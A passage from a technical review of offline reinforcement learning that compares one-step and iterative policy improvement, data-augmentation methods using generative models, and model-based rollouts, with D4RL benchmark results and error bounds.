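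The noise can easily make a bad move look better than a good one. From the inner square nearest the bottom left corner, the good square is 26 moves away, so going there and staying is worth $10 \times 0.9^{26} \approx 0.65$. If a neighbouring wall square happened to average +0.1 in the data, moving there and staying would seem to be worth 0.9, when it is really worth −4.5.

In the run shown by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the policy has the highest true value after one step of improvement. Further steps spread the overestimates of a few wall squares across the grid, and the learner receives no new rewards that could correct them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that walking robots pose a similar problem, since a robot can fall in many ways that rarely appear in data from a competent behaviour policy.

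### Results on D4RL

They first compared their three one-step variants with the best iterative scores that Fu and colleagues had reported. The best variant won on 10 of 16 datasets and tied on one. Differences in implementation could explain some of that, so they also ran all three algorithms with the same networks and the same divergence penalty:

| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
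| halfcheetah-medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| hopper-medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| halfcheetah-random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| walker2d-random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| hopper-random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

One round of improvement scores clearly higher on the medium datasets, by about 30 points on Hopper. It scores lower on halfcheetah-random, although all the scores there are poor.

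For each algorithm, they tried six penalty strengths and used the simulator to pick the best. A strictly offline user can't do that, and it probably makes the algorithms that take more steps look better than they would in offline use. When the penalty was weak, those algorithms often improved at first and then collapsed, whereas the one-step algorithm was much less sensitive to the penalty's strength. With a strong penalty, all three scored about the same because none of the policies moved far from $\beta$.

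### A second value network

If optimisation exploits errors in a value network, a network that played no part in the optimisation should not share the bias. Brandfonbrener and colleagues checked this on halfcheetah-medium. They saved policies at various points in the iterative algorithm's training and estimated their values with both the network from training and another trained from scratch on 1,000 new trajectories from an imitation of $\beta$. They obtained the true values by running each policy three times from each of 1,000 recorded state-action pairs.

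The training network overestimated the values, while the independent network did not show the same bias. The independent network's squared error still tended to grow as the policies moved away from $\beta$, as expected under distribution shift. So fresh data from $\beta$ removes the bias that comes from optimising against the same errors, but it doesn't make a distant policy easy to evaluate. This result comes from one dataset, and the extra trajectories came from the simulator, so an offline learner would have to hold back part of its data to make the same check.

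### When further steps help

Further steps spread errors, but they also spread information about real rewards. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed this in the gridworld by replacing the optimal fifth of the behaviour policy's moves with the worst possible ones, down and left, while keeping the number of trajectories the same. Multi-step learning then did far better than one step.

The worse behaviour policy visits the walls more often, so the data contain more samples of their noisy rewards. If the data held four samples for each wall square, the standard error of each average would be 0.5, and about 16% of the squares, or four or five of them, would wrongly appear to have a positive reward. With 25 samples each, 0.6% would, and most datasets would contain no such square. The worse policy also rarely reaches the good square, so its values in distant parts of the grid barely reflect that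 reward. One round of improvement on those values isn't enough to find the way to the good square.

This fits the result on halfcheetah-random, where the behaviour policy tries every kind of action but achieves almost nothing. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium HalfCheetah data, one step overtook the iterative algorithm after surprisingly few medium trajectories were added. As a rule of thumb, they suggest continuing past one step when the data has broad coverage, but they acknowledge that they have no theory for predicting which algorithm will do better for a given environment and behaviour policy.

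### One step or many since 2021

Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* that a one-step method, which stops after one round of improvement, can produce the same policy as a many-step method that penalizes its value estimates for unrecorded actions. The proof requires a particular penalty strength, a finite number of states and actions, exact values and an unusual loss function. They also tested practical methods on four D4RL datasets. The one-step method underestimated its returns on all four, which is the safe direction, while CQL, a popular many-step method with such a penalty, overestimated on two. But in a gridworld they designed for the purpose, the one-step policy moved away from the high reward in several squares, as did CQL with a strong penalty.

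Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the case for continuing. In their method, each new policy has to stay near the previous policy, not near $\beta$:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\hat Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)/\tau\right).$$

Repeating the improvement step provably converges to the best policy the data cover if states and actions are finite and the values are exact. The guarantee is loose. For four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, it bounds the shortfall after $k$ steps by about $167/\sqrt{k}$, so guaranteeing a shortfall below 1 takes almost 28,000 steps. If $\hat Q$ never changed, four steps would give $\beta\exp(4\hat Q/\tau)$, the same result as a single step with $\tau/4$. Iterating therefore helps only because the values are re-estimated, which also introduces the errors.

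On D4RL, the practical version from Hu and colleagues scored 64.4 on halfcheetah-medium, 98.5 on hopper-medium and 29.7 on halfcheetah-random, well above the one-step scores of 55.6, 83.3 and 6.9. The implementations differ in more than the number of improvement steps. The practical version also keeps every policy near the original data, and it performed poorly without this constraint. The results therefore support iteration when policies are kept near the data, and agree with Brandfonbrener and colleagues that iteration works poorly otherwise.

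Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, split a single improvement into up to four smaller stages, each kept close to the policy before it. They tested this on nine D4RL datasets with 18 settings of the total step size. Splitting made little difference when the total was small, with average scores of 66.6 for one stage and 69.1 for four. For intermediate totals, using four stages instead of one raised the average from 41.9 to 79.9. Excluding small totals, one stage scored below 20 in 53.7% of cases and four stages in 25.0%.

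Splitting the step therefore makes a bad setting less likely to ruin the policy, but the benefit is smaller when the setting is well chosen. When the total step size was chosen on two robots and tested on the third, four stages averaged 78.4 and one stage averaged 74.8, although four stages scored 8.9 points lower than one on HalfCheetah. In a control experiment, the later stages were kept close to the first policy instead of the preceding one. The average improved by only 0.73 points, but results on individual datasets ranged from 33 points better to 25 points worse.

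Some of the four-stage method's advantage may come from evaluating only near the data, as the one-step argument recommends, so these results do not refute that argument. The single-stage method here is TD3+BC, an iterative actor-critic whose value network keeps evaluating the changing policy. In the four-stage version, the value network evaluates only the first and most conservative policy, while the robot runs the fourth. Choi and colleagues found that the first policy stayed closer to the recorded actions than the TD3+BC policy did, while the fourth moved farther away.

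The most surprising support for stopping after one round comes from very large datasets. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four hard OGBench tasks, including a puzzle and a maze for a simulated humanoid. Standard offline algorithms scored far below the maximum even with all the data. Their method, SHARSA, estimates the value of the behaviour policy, draws several subgoals from a model that imitates that policy, and pursues the one with the highest estimated value. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, although neither mastered them all.

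SHARSA also plans in longer steps, which accounts for much of its success. But when Park and colleagues kept the longer steps and replaced the behaviour policy's values with those of IQL, an algorithm that approximates the value of the best recorded actions, performance did not improve. Under the coverage argument, the change should have helped with data this broad. Coverage may be necessary but not sufficient for further rounds of improvement to help.

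Park and colleagues also give a reason not to expect too much from stopping early. In a test task with a chain of up to 4,096 states, value errors grew with distance from the goal, even when the data covered all states and actions uniformly. A one-step method that learns the value of $\beta$ by bootstrapping can also accumulate this kind of error.

Many of the highest recent scores come from iterative methods with safeguards. In *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025) raise the value of an unrecorded action if it should lead to a better state than the recorded actions do, and lower it otherwise. They report leading results on almost all D4RL tasks. In *Drift Q-Learning*, Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026) report that their iterative method scored 60 on OGBench's giant ant maze, against 26 for the next best method. They don't compare it with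 a method that stops after one round of improvement; "one-step" in their paper means producing an action in a single pass through the network. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) still treat accumulating error as a problem for offline methods, and reduce it by sampling actions whose values are less uncertain.

The claim that one step beats the best iterative methods is therefore out of date, though the explanation of why iteration fails without safeguards has held up much better.

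### Loops that add rollouts

The argument for stopping after one round depends on reusing the same data and evaluating policies that didn't collect it. Real rollouts change both conditions. If the latest policy collects a new batch in the environment, the next evaluation can use that policy's own actions. Repeating this process is closer to taking a series of first steps than to making multi-step improvements on a fixed dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that fresh data prevents iterative error exploitation in online learning.

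In the gridworld, suppose the +0.1 average for a wall square came from four samples. If a policy goes there and records 100 more rewards averaging −0.5, the combined average falls to −0.48, so one batch is enough to correct the mistake.

Filtering can undo this benefit. If the loop kept only the highest tenth of the 100 new rewards, those ten would average about +1.26, and the combined average would rise to 0.93. Filtering whole trajectories, whose returns sum many rewards, has a weaker effect in the same direction. The policy can be trained to imitate successes alone, but the value network should also be trained on failures.

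The robot-learning method in *RL-100* (2025) alternates cautious offline improvement with new rollouts on the robot, which it adds to the dataset before retraining. Within each round, it can still improve the policy several times on the same batch. The argument for stopping after one step applies fully to these updates, even though the next batch may reveal any damage they do.

When a learned model generates and scores the rollouts, adding them cannot correct the error $\varepsilon$ and can hide it. If the model wrongly gives a wall square a reward of +0.1, a thousand generated visits will repeat that reward, and a penalty that shrinks with the number of visits will nearly disappear. The case for stopping early is then at least as strong as in the original study, unless the generated trajectories stay where the model's errors are small.

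## The case for generating trajectories close to the data

A learned model is most likely to be accurate near the data it was trained on, so some researchers let it generate new trajectories only there. This limits the errors, but the benefit is uncertain because all of the model's information about the environment came from the original data, which a learner could use directly.

### Can a model's own samples add information?

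Call the environment $M$, the original dataset $D_0$ and the generated trajectories $\tilde D$. If the generator uses only $D_0$ and random numbers, then

$$I(M;\tilde D \mid D_0) = 0.$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the generated trajectories add about the environment beyond what is in the data. It is zero, however many trajectories are generated. The generated trajectories can also make an estimate look better supported than it is, as with the thousand generated visits to a wall square.

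van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, made a practical version of this objection. They compared learned models with replay, which stores real transitions and trains on them repeatedly. A perfect model that starts only from recorded states gives the same updates as replay, so an imperfect one should probably do no better. On Atari games, their replay-based agent outscored a model-based agent while using less experience and computation. For linear value estimates the equivalence is exact: fitting a linear model to the data and solving it fully gives the same answer as a least-squares method that uses the data directly.

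They note that this exact result does not carry over directly to neural networks or to learning a policy. A neural network rarely learns everything it could from its data, so generated trajectories might help by presenting the same information in a form that is easier to learn from. They could join parts of different recordings, smooth out noise, or give a large network more to train on.

### Joining, smoothing and training signal

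Joining parts of different recordings is called stitching, and the D4RL mazes test it. A policy that imitates whole recordings may never take a route that no single recording completes, but a generated trajectory can give it an example of that route. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, algorithms that bootstrap values need such examples less, because a Bellman backup carries the value of a good state back to the states that lead to it, even if the recording as a whole was poor. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this implicit stitching.

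Smoothing should help most when the data are scarce or noisy. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed a simple case, a model that repeatedly retrains on its own predictions. No new information enters, yet such models often predict better on unseen data. They proved that in a broad class of regression problems the retraining acts as stronger regularisation, a preference for simple functions. Each round multiplies component $k$ of the labels by

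$$\frac{d_k}{c + d_k},$$

where $d_k$ is larger for patterns that the regulariser favours, usually smooth ones, and $c$ sets its strength. With $c = 0.1$, one round keeps 91% of a component with $d = 1$ and 50% of one with $d = 0.1$. If $c$ stayed the same for five rounds, 62% of the first and 3% of the second would remain. In the full analysis $c$ changes from round to round, but the lesson is similar. Early rounds can remove noise, later ones remove real structure too, and eventually the predictions collapse to zero.

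A large network can also memorise a small dataset, and generated data give it more varied examples to fit. This explanation overlaps with smoothing, but it also implies that the benefit should depend on network size.

| Source of the benefit | Where gains should be largest | What further rounds should do |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Mixed data; learners that imitate whole sequences | Help until no better connections remain |
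| Smoothing | Small or noisy datasets | Help briefly, then hurt |
| More training signal | Large networks on small datasets | Add little once the network fits well |

Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested joining in a nearly pure form. For each state along a recorded trajectory, their method searches the dataset for a better next state. The candidate must have a higher estimated value than the recorded next state, and a group of learned models must consider it at least as likely to come next. Other models supply the connecting action and its reward. All the states are therefore real, and only the connections are guesses. A policy then imitates the new trajectories, with these average D4RL scores over three robots:

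| Dataset | Imitating the original data | Imitating the joined data |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 57.9 | 62.1 |
| Medium-replay | 34.3 | 50.5 |
| Medium-expert | 77.1 | 96.8 |
| Expert | 104.3 | 104.6 |

The gains are largest on mixed data and almost absent on expert data, as we would expect if they came from joining trajectories. But the method also removes poor trajectories. On medium-expert data, that alone could explain the gain, since a policy that imitates only the expert data scores 104.3.

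Hepburn and Montana repeated the procedure, re-estimating the state values each time. They left the dynamics models unchanged because they had no new information about the environment. A longer version, *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications* (2022), uses five rounds and accepts a new trajectory only if its predicted return exceeds the old one's by a set margin. Some margin seems wise because each round's predicted rewards are used in the next round's value estimates, where an overrated connection can attract more trajectories.

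### How the Bootstrapped Transformer works

The Bootstrapped Transformer of Wang and colleagues also generates new states, but only at the end of a real recording. It builds on the Trajectory Transformer, which turns a trajectory into a string of tokens and learns to predict the next one, as a language model does. Each number in the state and action becomes a token, as do the reward and the remaining return. One HalfCheetah step, with 17 state numbers and 6 action numbers, therefore takes 25 tokens. To act, the model extends several candidate sequences and follows the one with the highest predicted return.

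Wang and colleagues first train the model on recordings alone. After a chosen share of the training, they start the loop. For each batch of recorded segments, typically ten steps long, the model does the following:

1. It keeps the beginning of each segment and generates a new version of the last $T'$ steps.
2. It scores each result by its own confidence.
3. It keeps the most confident few per cent and trains on them.

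If the generated tokens are $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the confidence is their average log-probability,

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}).$$

For a single new HalfCheetah step, $n$ is 25.

Because this score ignores return, the filter may well reject a correct continuation that shows a fast gallop if most of the data show a slow trot. The filter therefore doesn't reliably raise the average return of the data. Any improvement has to come from a model that predicts better, and the method searches for high returns only when the model acts.

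A model can generate the new steps in two ways. In *autoregressive* generation, each new token depends on the new tokens before it, as when a language model writes a sentence. Errors can accumulate, but the trajectory can also move further from the recorded one. In *teacher-forced* generation, each new token depends on the recorded tokens before it, so the model can produce all of them in one pass. The result stays closer to the recording but is somewhat less consistent, because the model predicts the new reward from the recorded action rather than the new one. Training took 10 to 16 hours on one graphics processor with teacher-forced generation, compared with 20 to 72 hours with autoregressive generation.

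Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of their method. One uses each generated trajectory once, and the other keeps it in the dataset for the rest of training. Both amount to many small rounds within one training run, and the published scores are only for the finished models.

### What it gained, and where it lost

Over nine D4RL datasets, the best version averaged 81.9. The Trajectory Transformer scored 70.1 when Wang and colleagues reproduced it, and 69.4 when they gave it equal extra training on real segments. Adding random noise to the recordings brought it to 71.1, and repeating the real segments that were easiest for the model to predict brought it to at most 71.9. So neither longer training nor extra weight on typical data explains the gain.

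However, the reproduced baseline may be weak. In a table of earlier results, *AdaptDiffuser* (Liang, Mu and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for the original Trajectory Transformer that average 78.9 on datasets with the same names. The gain over that figure is 3 points rather than 12.

The gain is also uneven. Just over half of it comes from hopper-medium-expert (66.2 to 102.3) and walker2d-medium-replay (66.9 to 87.6). Scores on both varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 23.4 and 35.5 for the baseline and 19.4 and 9.9 for the new method. With the five separately trained models per dataset as the independent trials, the Hopper gain is about 2.7 standard errors and the Walker2d gain only 1.3. The increase on halfcheetah-medium, from 46.1 to 50.6, is much smaller but more certain, at over six standard errors.

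On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the mean rose from 81.4 to 94.0 and the standard deviation fell from 22.8 to 1.0. Part of the benefit there seems to come from fewer failed training runs, which is more consistent with smoothing than with joining.

Wang and colleagues then replaced part of the medium-replay data with random behaviour, and the ranking changed:

| Method | Nine standard datasets | 20% random | 40% random | 60% random |
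|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer | 70.1 | 57.2 | 53.7 | 32.5 |
| Autoregressive, used once | 81.9 | 50.8 | 47.6 | 25.7 |
| Autoregressive, kept | 79.1 | 66.0 | 61.6 | 44.8 |
| Teacher-forced, used once | 79.9 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 17.6 |
| Teacher-forced, kept | 80.9 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 28.0 |

Both teacher-forced versions and the version with the best standard score do worse than the baseline on all three mixtures. A confidence filter might work less well when poor behaviour is common, but that doesn't explain why keeping autoregressive data helps so much. The method made little difference on purely random or purely expert data.

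On Adroit, the robot-hand tasks in D4RL, Wang and colleagues used only teacher-forced generation because autoregressive generation took too long. Keeping the generated data raised the average score over twelve datasets from 20.1 to 23.7, while using it once lowered the average to 19.4. On expert hammering data, the score fell from 15.5 to below 1 in both versions. On human demonstrations of twirling a pen, it rose from 36.4 to 54.3 when the generated data was kept but fell to 28.4 when it was used once. These changes are hard to interpret because the standard deviation was 39.7 for the hammering baseline and above 50 for every version on the human pen data. On the eight datasets with published scores for CQL, the many-step method that penalises values for unrecorded actions, CQL averages 14.6 and the better version of the Bootstrapped Transformer averages 10.9.

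The method is also sensitive to its settings. When the loop started too early, the model was still inaccurate and its errors entered later training. When it started too late, there was little left to gain. Adding more generated trajectories helped at first and then hurt, probably because less confident ones were included. With teacher-forced generation, scores generally fell as $T'$ rose from one step to nine, and a single step worked best. The self-generated data that worked best in this study therefore stayed very close to the recordings.

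Generated trajectories may not help other learning algorithms. When Wang and colleagues added them to CQL's training data, its average score fell from 77.6 to 18.2. One likely reason is that CQL needs continuous numbers, and converting the generated tokens back into numbers loses precision. Still, the result shows that data can improve the model that generated them but do little for another algorithm, or even harm it.

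### One round with a diffusion generator

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data. To generate a sample, it starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. It can produce all the steps of a trajectory together, which avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts one step at a time.

*Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2023) uses a generative model to produce single transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. In the offline setting, the method, SynthER, runs for one round. The model trains on the dataset and then generates five million transitions, which entirely replace the original data. On the standard locomotion datasets, scores hardly changed, roughly as the objection would lead us to expect when real data are plentiful: they went from 59.0 to 60.0 for TD3+BC, from 62.1 to 63.7 for IQL, and from 92.9 to 92.6 for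 EDAC, an algorithm that penalises uncertain values.

The benefits appeared when data were scarce. With 3% of the walker2d-medium-expert data, SynthER brought performance close to the level reached with the full dataset. Lu and colleagues also checked generated transitions against the simulator, using 15% of walker2d-medium-replay. These transitions were further from the recorded data than noisy copies of it were, but they matched the true dynamics much better. The generator had evidently learned regularities that hold between the recorded points, and this supports smoothing.

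Lu and colleagues tested the training-signal account by making TD3+BC's networks about six times larger. The larger networks averaged 59.5 with the original data, almost the same as the small networks, and 65.9 with the generated data. But larger networks didn't improve IQL or EDAC, so the benefit depends on the algorithm. Adding more generated data also eventually stopped helping, at around five million transitions on walker2d-medium-replay.

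Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *GTA*, generate whole segments and steer them towards higher returns. They take a recorded segment, add noise to part of the way, and let the diffusion model clean it up while aiming for a higher return than the original:

$$\hat y = \alpha \sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t} r_i, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

If the recorded return from that point on was 5,000 and $\alpha$ is 1.3, the target return is 6,500. A second setting, $\mu$, controls how much noise to add. A small $\mu$ preserves most of the recording, and $\mu = 1$ erases nearly all of it. GTA generates all its data in a single round before policy training starts, so errors in the policy cannot affect the generated data.

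| Algorithm | Original data | With SynthER | With GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 76.9 | 78.6 | 84.6 |
| CQL | 78.6 | 81.2 | 85.3 |
| IQL | 78.5 | 82.0 | 86.1 |
| MCQ | 84.5 | 82.8 | 85.9 |

These are averages over nine locomotion datasets (MCQ is another cautious value-based method). Joining recordings would not be expected to produce such gains by itself in value-based algorithms, because their backups already do this. A likelier explanation is that most of these algorithms keep the policy near the data, so better data move it towards better actions.

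A model given a target of 6,500 might generate higher rewards without generating better steps. To check this, Lee and colleagues computed the true rewards of the generated steps in the simulator. These were higher than with the other augmentation methods, and the dynamics errors were comparably low. Generating single transitions gave a dynamics error at least five times as large as generating segments longer than 16 steps.

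The best distance from the data depended on the quality of the data. More noise improved scores on halfcheetah-medium, but on halfcheetah-medium-expert $\mu = 0.25$ was best and more noise lowered scores. With one cautious setting for all nine datasets, TD3+BC averaged 79.9, only 3 points higher than with the original data. More than half of GTA's 7.7-point gain therefore depends on tuning the settings for each dataset, which a strictly offline user may find difficult.

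Lee and colleagues also found that SynthER can reduce performance. With IQL, it lowered the average score over nine maze tasks from 52.0 to 37.0, while GTA raised it to 62.8. In mazes with sparse rewards, most of the useful information is in how sequences of many steps reach the goal, and isolated transitions may obscure it. In Lee and colleagues' tests on eight image-based datasets, SynthER lowered the average from 42.7 to 27.5, although Lu and colleagues had reported an increase from 51.7 to 56.5 on the same benchmark. SynthER's benefits therefore seem to depend heavily on implementation details.

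### What a second round adds

AdaptDiffuser (Liang et al.) repeats the process and reports the results of each round. It extends Diffuser, which plans by generating a trajectory and using the gradient of the reward to push it towards higher returns. In each round, the model generates trajectories this way, and a rule-based filter computes the actions needed to move between the generated states and applies them. The filter rejects trajectories whose resulting states differ too much from the generated ones, then rejects those whose return is below a threshold. The remaining trajectories join the training data, and the model continues training on the enlarged set.

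| Dataset | Diffuser | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.8 | 43.8 | 44.2 |
| hopper-medium | 74.3 | 95.4 | 96.6 |
| walker2d-medium | 79.6 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 88.9 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 103.3 | 110.7 | 111.6 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 106.9 | 107.7 | 108.2 |
| Average | 82.6 | 88.4 | 89.1 |

The first round added 5.7 points on average, most of it on hopper-medium, and the second added 0.7. With three seeds per dataset, every second-round increase is smaller than its standard error. But all six scores rose in the second round, which would happen by chance one time in 64 if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. So a small real gain is plausible, but two rounds are too few to show whether a third would help, hurt or make no difference. The Diffuser scores come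 from its original paper, so differences in implementation may account for part of the first-round gain.

Each locomotion round added 50,000 generated steps to a dataset of one or two million, so most of the data was still original. The filter on halfcheetah-medium was also mild. Its threshold rose from a return of 5,005 (a D4RL score of 42.6) in the first round to 5,150 (43.7) in the second, about the level Diffuser already reached.

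These thresholds suggest that the loop may not have been strictly offline. The HalfCheetah expert earns about 12 per step, so a return of 5,005 requires hundreds of steps, but AdaptDiffuser plans only 32 steps ahead. Each trajectory that passed must have combined many plans. If the simulator supplied the states between them, the loop was measuring real returns. Liang and colleagues also define their feasibility check using the environment's own transition function. The small second-round gain may therefore overstate what a strictly offline loop would achieve.

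Newer generators offer little evidence about later rounds. *BiTrajDiff* starts from a recorded state and generates both a possible future and a possible past, so that a new trajectory can connect different parts of the data through a real state. It stops adding generated data once they reach a set proportion of the original data. The backward half may be safer. In a small gridworld, van Hasselt and colleagues found that a model generating backwards led to faster learning than one generating forwards. They suggest that an error in a backward step changes the value of an imagined state, whereas an error in a forward step changes the value of a real one. *Goal-Conditioned Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another approach, DiffStitch, which connects low-reward trajectories to high-reward ones. *MASTARS* (2026) extends return-guided generation to teams of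 agents.

### Information from outside the dataset

A generator can add information if it draws on something besides $D_0$. Liang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had recordings only of stacking blocks. They guided the generated trajectories with a reward function for a new task, picking up blocks and placing them in set positions. The reward function added information about the goal but not about how the arm moves. Their method, AdaptDiffuser, averaged 37.5 on the new task, against 31.7 for Diffuser.

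Recordings from a related environment can supply some of that missing knowledge. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines data from a target environment with data from an environment that has different dynamics. Its filter first keeps the generated trajectories that best fit the target's dynamics, then takes their predicted returns into account. This order makes sense because a trajectory with a high predicted return is of little use if the target robot can't perform it.

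The most direct source of new real data is the environment. In an online version of SynthER, Lu and colleagues retrained the generator after every 10,000 real steps and generated a million new transitions each time. The learner trained on equal shares of real and generated data and made 20 updates per real step. Without the generated data, that update rate harms the same algorithm on average. With it, the learner matched or beat a method designed for such high rates on most of the six tasks. The loop runs for many rounds, but each round starts with new real data from the latest policy.

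## The case for rollouts in a learned dynamics model

Trajectories that stay close to the recordings can teach a policy little about behaviour that nobody recorded. A learned dynamics model predicts the next state and reward for any action the policy chooses, so the policy can try unrecorded behaviour, such as a fast gallop, inside the model and learn from the predicted result. But the predictions become less reliable as the policy moves away from the data, so researchers combine these rollouts with safeguards. They disagree about which errors the safeguards correct.

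### A buffer that refills during training

Many current methods build on MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*. The offline version works as follows.

1. Train several networks on the dataset to predict the next state and reward. Together they form the dynamics model.
2. Pick states at random from the dataset.
3. From each state, let the current policy act in the model for $k$ steps, and store the predicted steps in a synthetic buffer.
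4. Update the value network and the policy on a mixture of synthetic and recorded steps.
5. Drop the oldest synthetic data and go back to picking states, now with the updated policy.

Each pass is a small round of self-training that doesn't filter out poor rollouts. Value learning can use these as well as good ones, because a rollout that ends in a fall lowers the estimated value of the actions before it. But as in any strictly offline loop, there is no way to detect that a predicted gallop is physically impossible.

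The synthetic data soon outnumber the real data. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, generated 50,000 rollouts per pass and kept those from the last five passes. With five-step rollouts, a thousand passes generate 250 million steps from a dataset of about a million. Real steps made up either 5% or half of each training batch, depending on the dataset. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, updates often use 5 to 20 times as many synthetic steps as real ones once the model is good enough.

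MBPO's dynamics model consists of seven networks, and each prediction comes from one chosen at random. Every network predicts an average next state and a variance around it. The variance represents randomness in the environment, while disagreement between the networks indicates a lack of data. Several of the safeguards use either the variance or the disagreement as a warning sign.

### How prediction error grows with rollout length

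Suppose the same policy runs in the real environment and in the model, from the same starting states. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the total variation distance between the two state distributions after $t$ steps, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Let $\delta$ be an upper bound on the model's average one-step error, also measured in total variation, over the states the policy visits in the real environment.

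A difference after $t$ steps has two possible sources. The distributions may already have differed a step earlier, which contributes at most $\epsilon_{t-1}$, or the latest prediction may be wrong, which contributes at most $\delta$. Therefore

$$\epsilon_t \le \epsilon_{t-1} + \delta, \qquad\text{and since } \epsilon_0 = 0,\qquad \epsilon_t \le t\,\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the distance is at most 0.05 after five steps. After 100 steps of a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, and no longer guarantees anything.

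The derivation requires the model's error to be small on the states the *current* policy visits. Training keeps the error small only on states from the behaviour policy, so $\delta$ can rise as the policy changes, even though the model stays the same.

Total variation also ignores how far apart two states are. If a network multiplies small input errors by $L$, the distance between the predicted and true positions follows the same recursion as the errors between rounds. This distance stays bounded if $L$ is below 1, but with $L = 1.1$ it is about 16 times the one-step error after ten steps and 138,000 times after a hundred. A modest difference in $L$ between two networks can therefore determine whether long rollouts are usable.

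### The bound behind short rollouts

Janner and colleagues start their rollouts from recorded states so that the model has to predict only a few steps, however long the task is. They bound the true return $\eta[\pi]$ of a new policy by the return $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$ estimated from such rollouts, minus an allowance for error. In simplified form, the bound is

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi + k\,\epsilon_{m'}\right).$$

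Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's one-step error under the new policy. The first term in the brackets arises because the rollouts start from states that an older policy visited. It shrinks as $k$ grows, since the new policy has more time to reach states of its own. The second term is the accumulated model error, which grows with $k$.

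Lengthening the rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps therefore lowers the allowance exactly when

$$\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}.$$

So a model is worth using only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best lengths are:

| Model error $\epsilon_{m'}$ | Best rollout length $k$ |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 (do not use the model) |
| 0.09 | 11 |
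| 0.05 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 230 |

An earlier version of the bound used only the model error $\epsilon_m$ under the old policy and added a worst-case $2\epsilon_\pi$ for the change of policy. The condition then becomes $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$, which can never hold, so the best rollout length is always zero. Janner and colleagues measured how quickly the error grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the model had more training data, which they used to justify replacing the worst case with an estimate.

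The bound is too loose to set $k$ in practice. In the last row of the table, the allowance is still about 658 times $r_{\max}$, although no discounted return can exceed 100 times $r_{\max}$. The bound also favours much longer rollouts than MBPO's, which last at most 25 steps. The case for short rollouts therefore rests more on experiments than on the bound.

On Hopper, increasing the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15 during training gave the best results, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match SAC's performance after 3 million. Giving SAC as many updates per real step as MBPO, without a model, sped it up only slightly.

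Janner and colleagues also looked for signs that the policy was exploiting the model's errors. On Hopper, predicted and real returns were closely correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. These results are encouraging, but MBPO collects new data with its latest policy and retrains the model every 1,000 real steps, a correction that an offline learner lacks.

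### Safeguards for a fixed dataset

The simplest safeguard is to make uncertain predictions less attractive. MOPO, a 2020 method by Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and co-workers, lowers the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda \max_i \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F.$$

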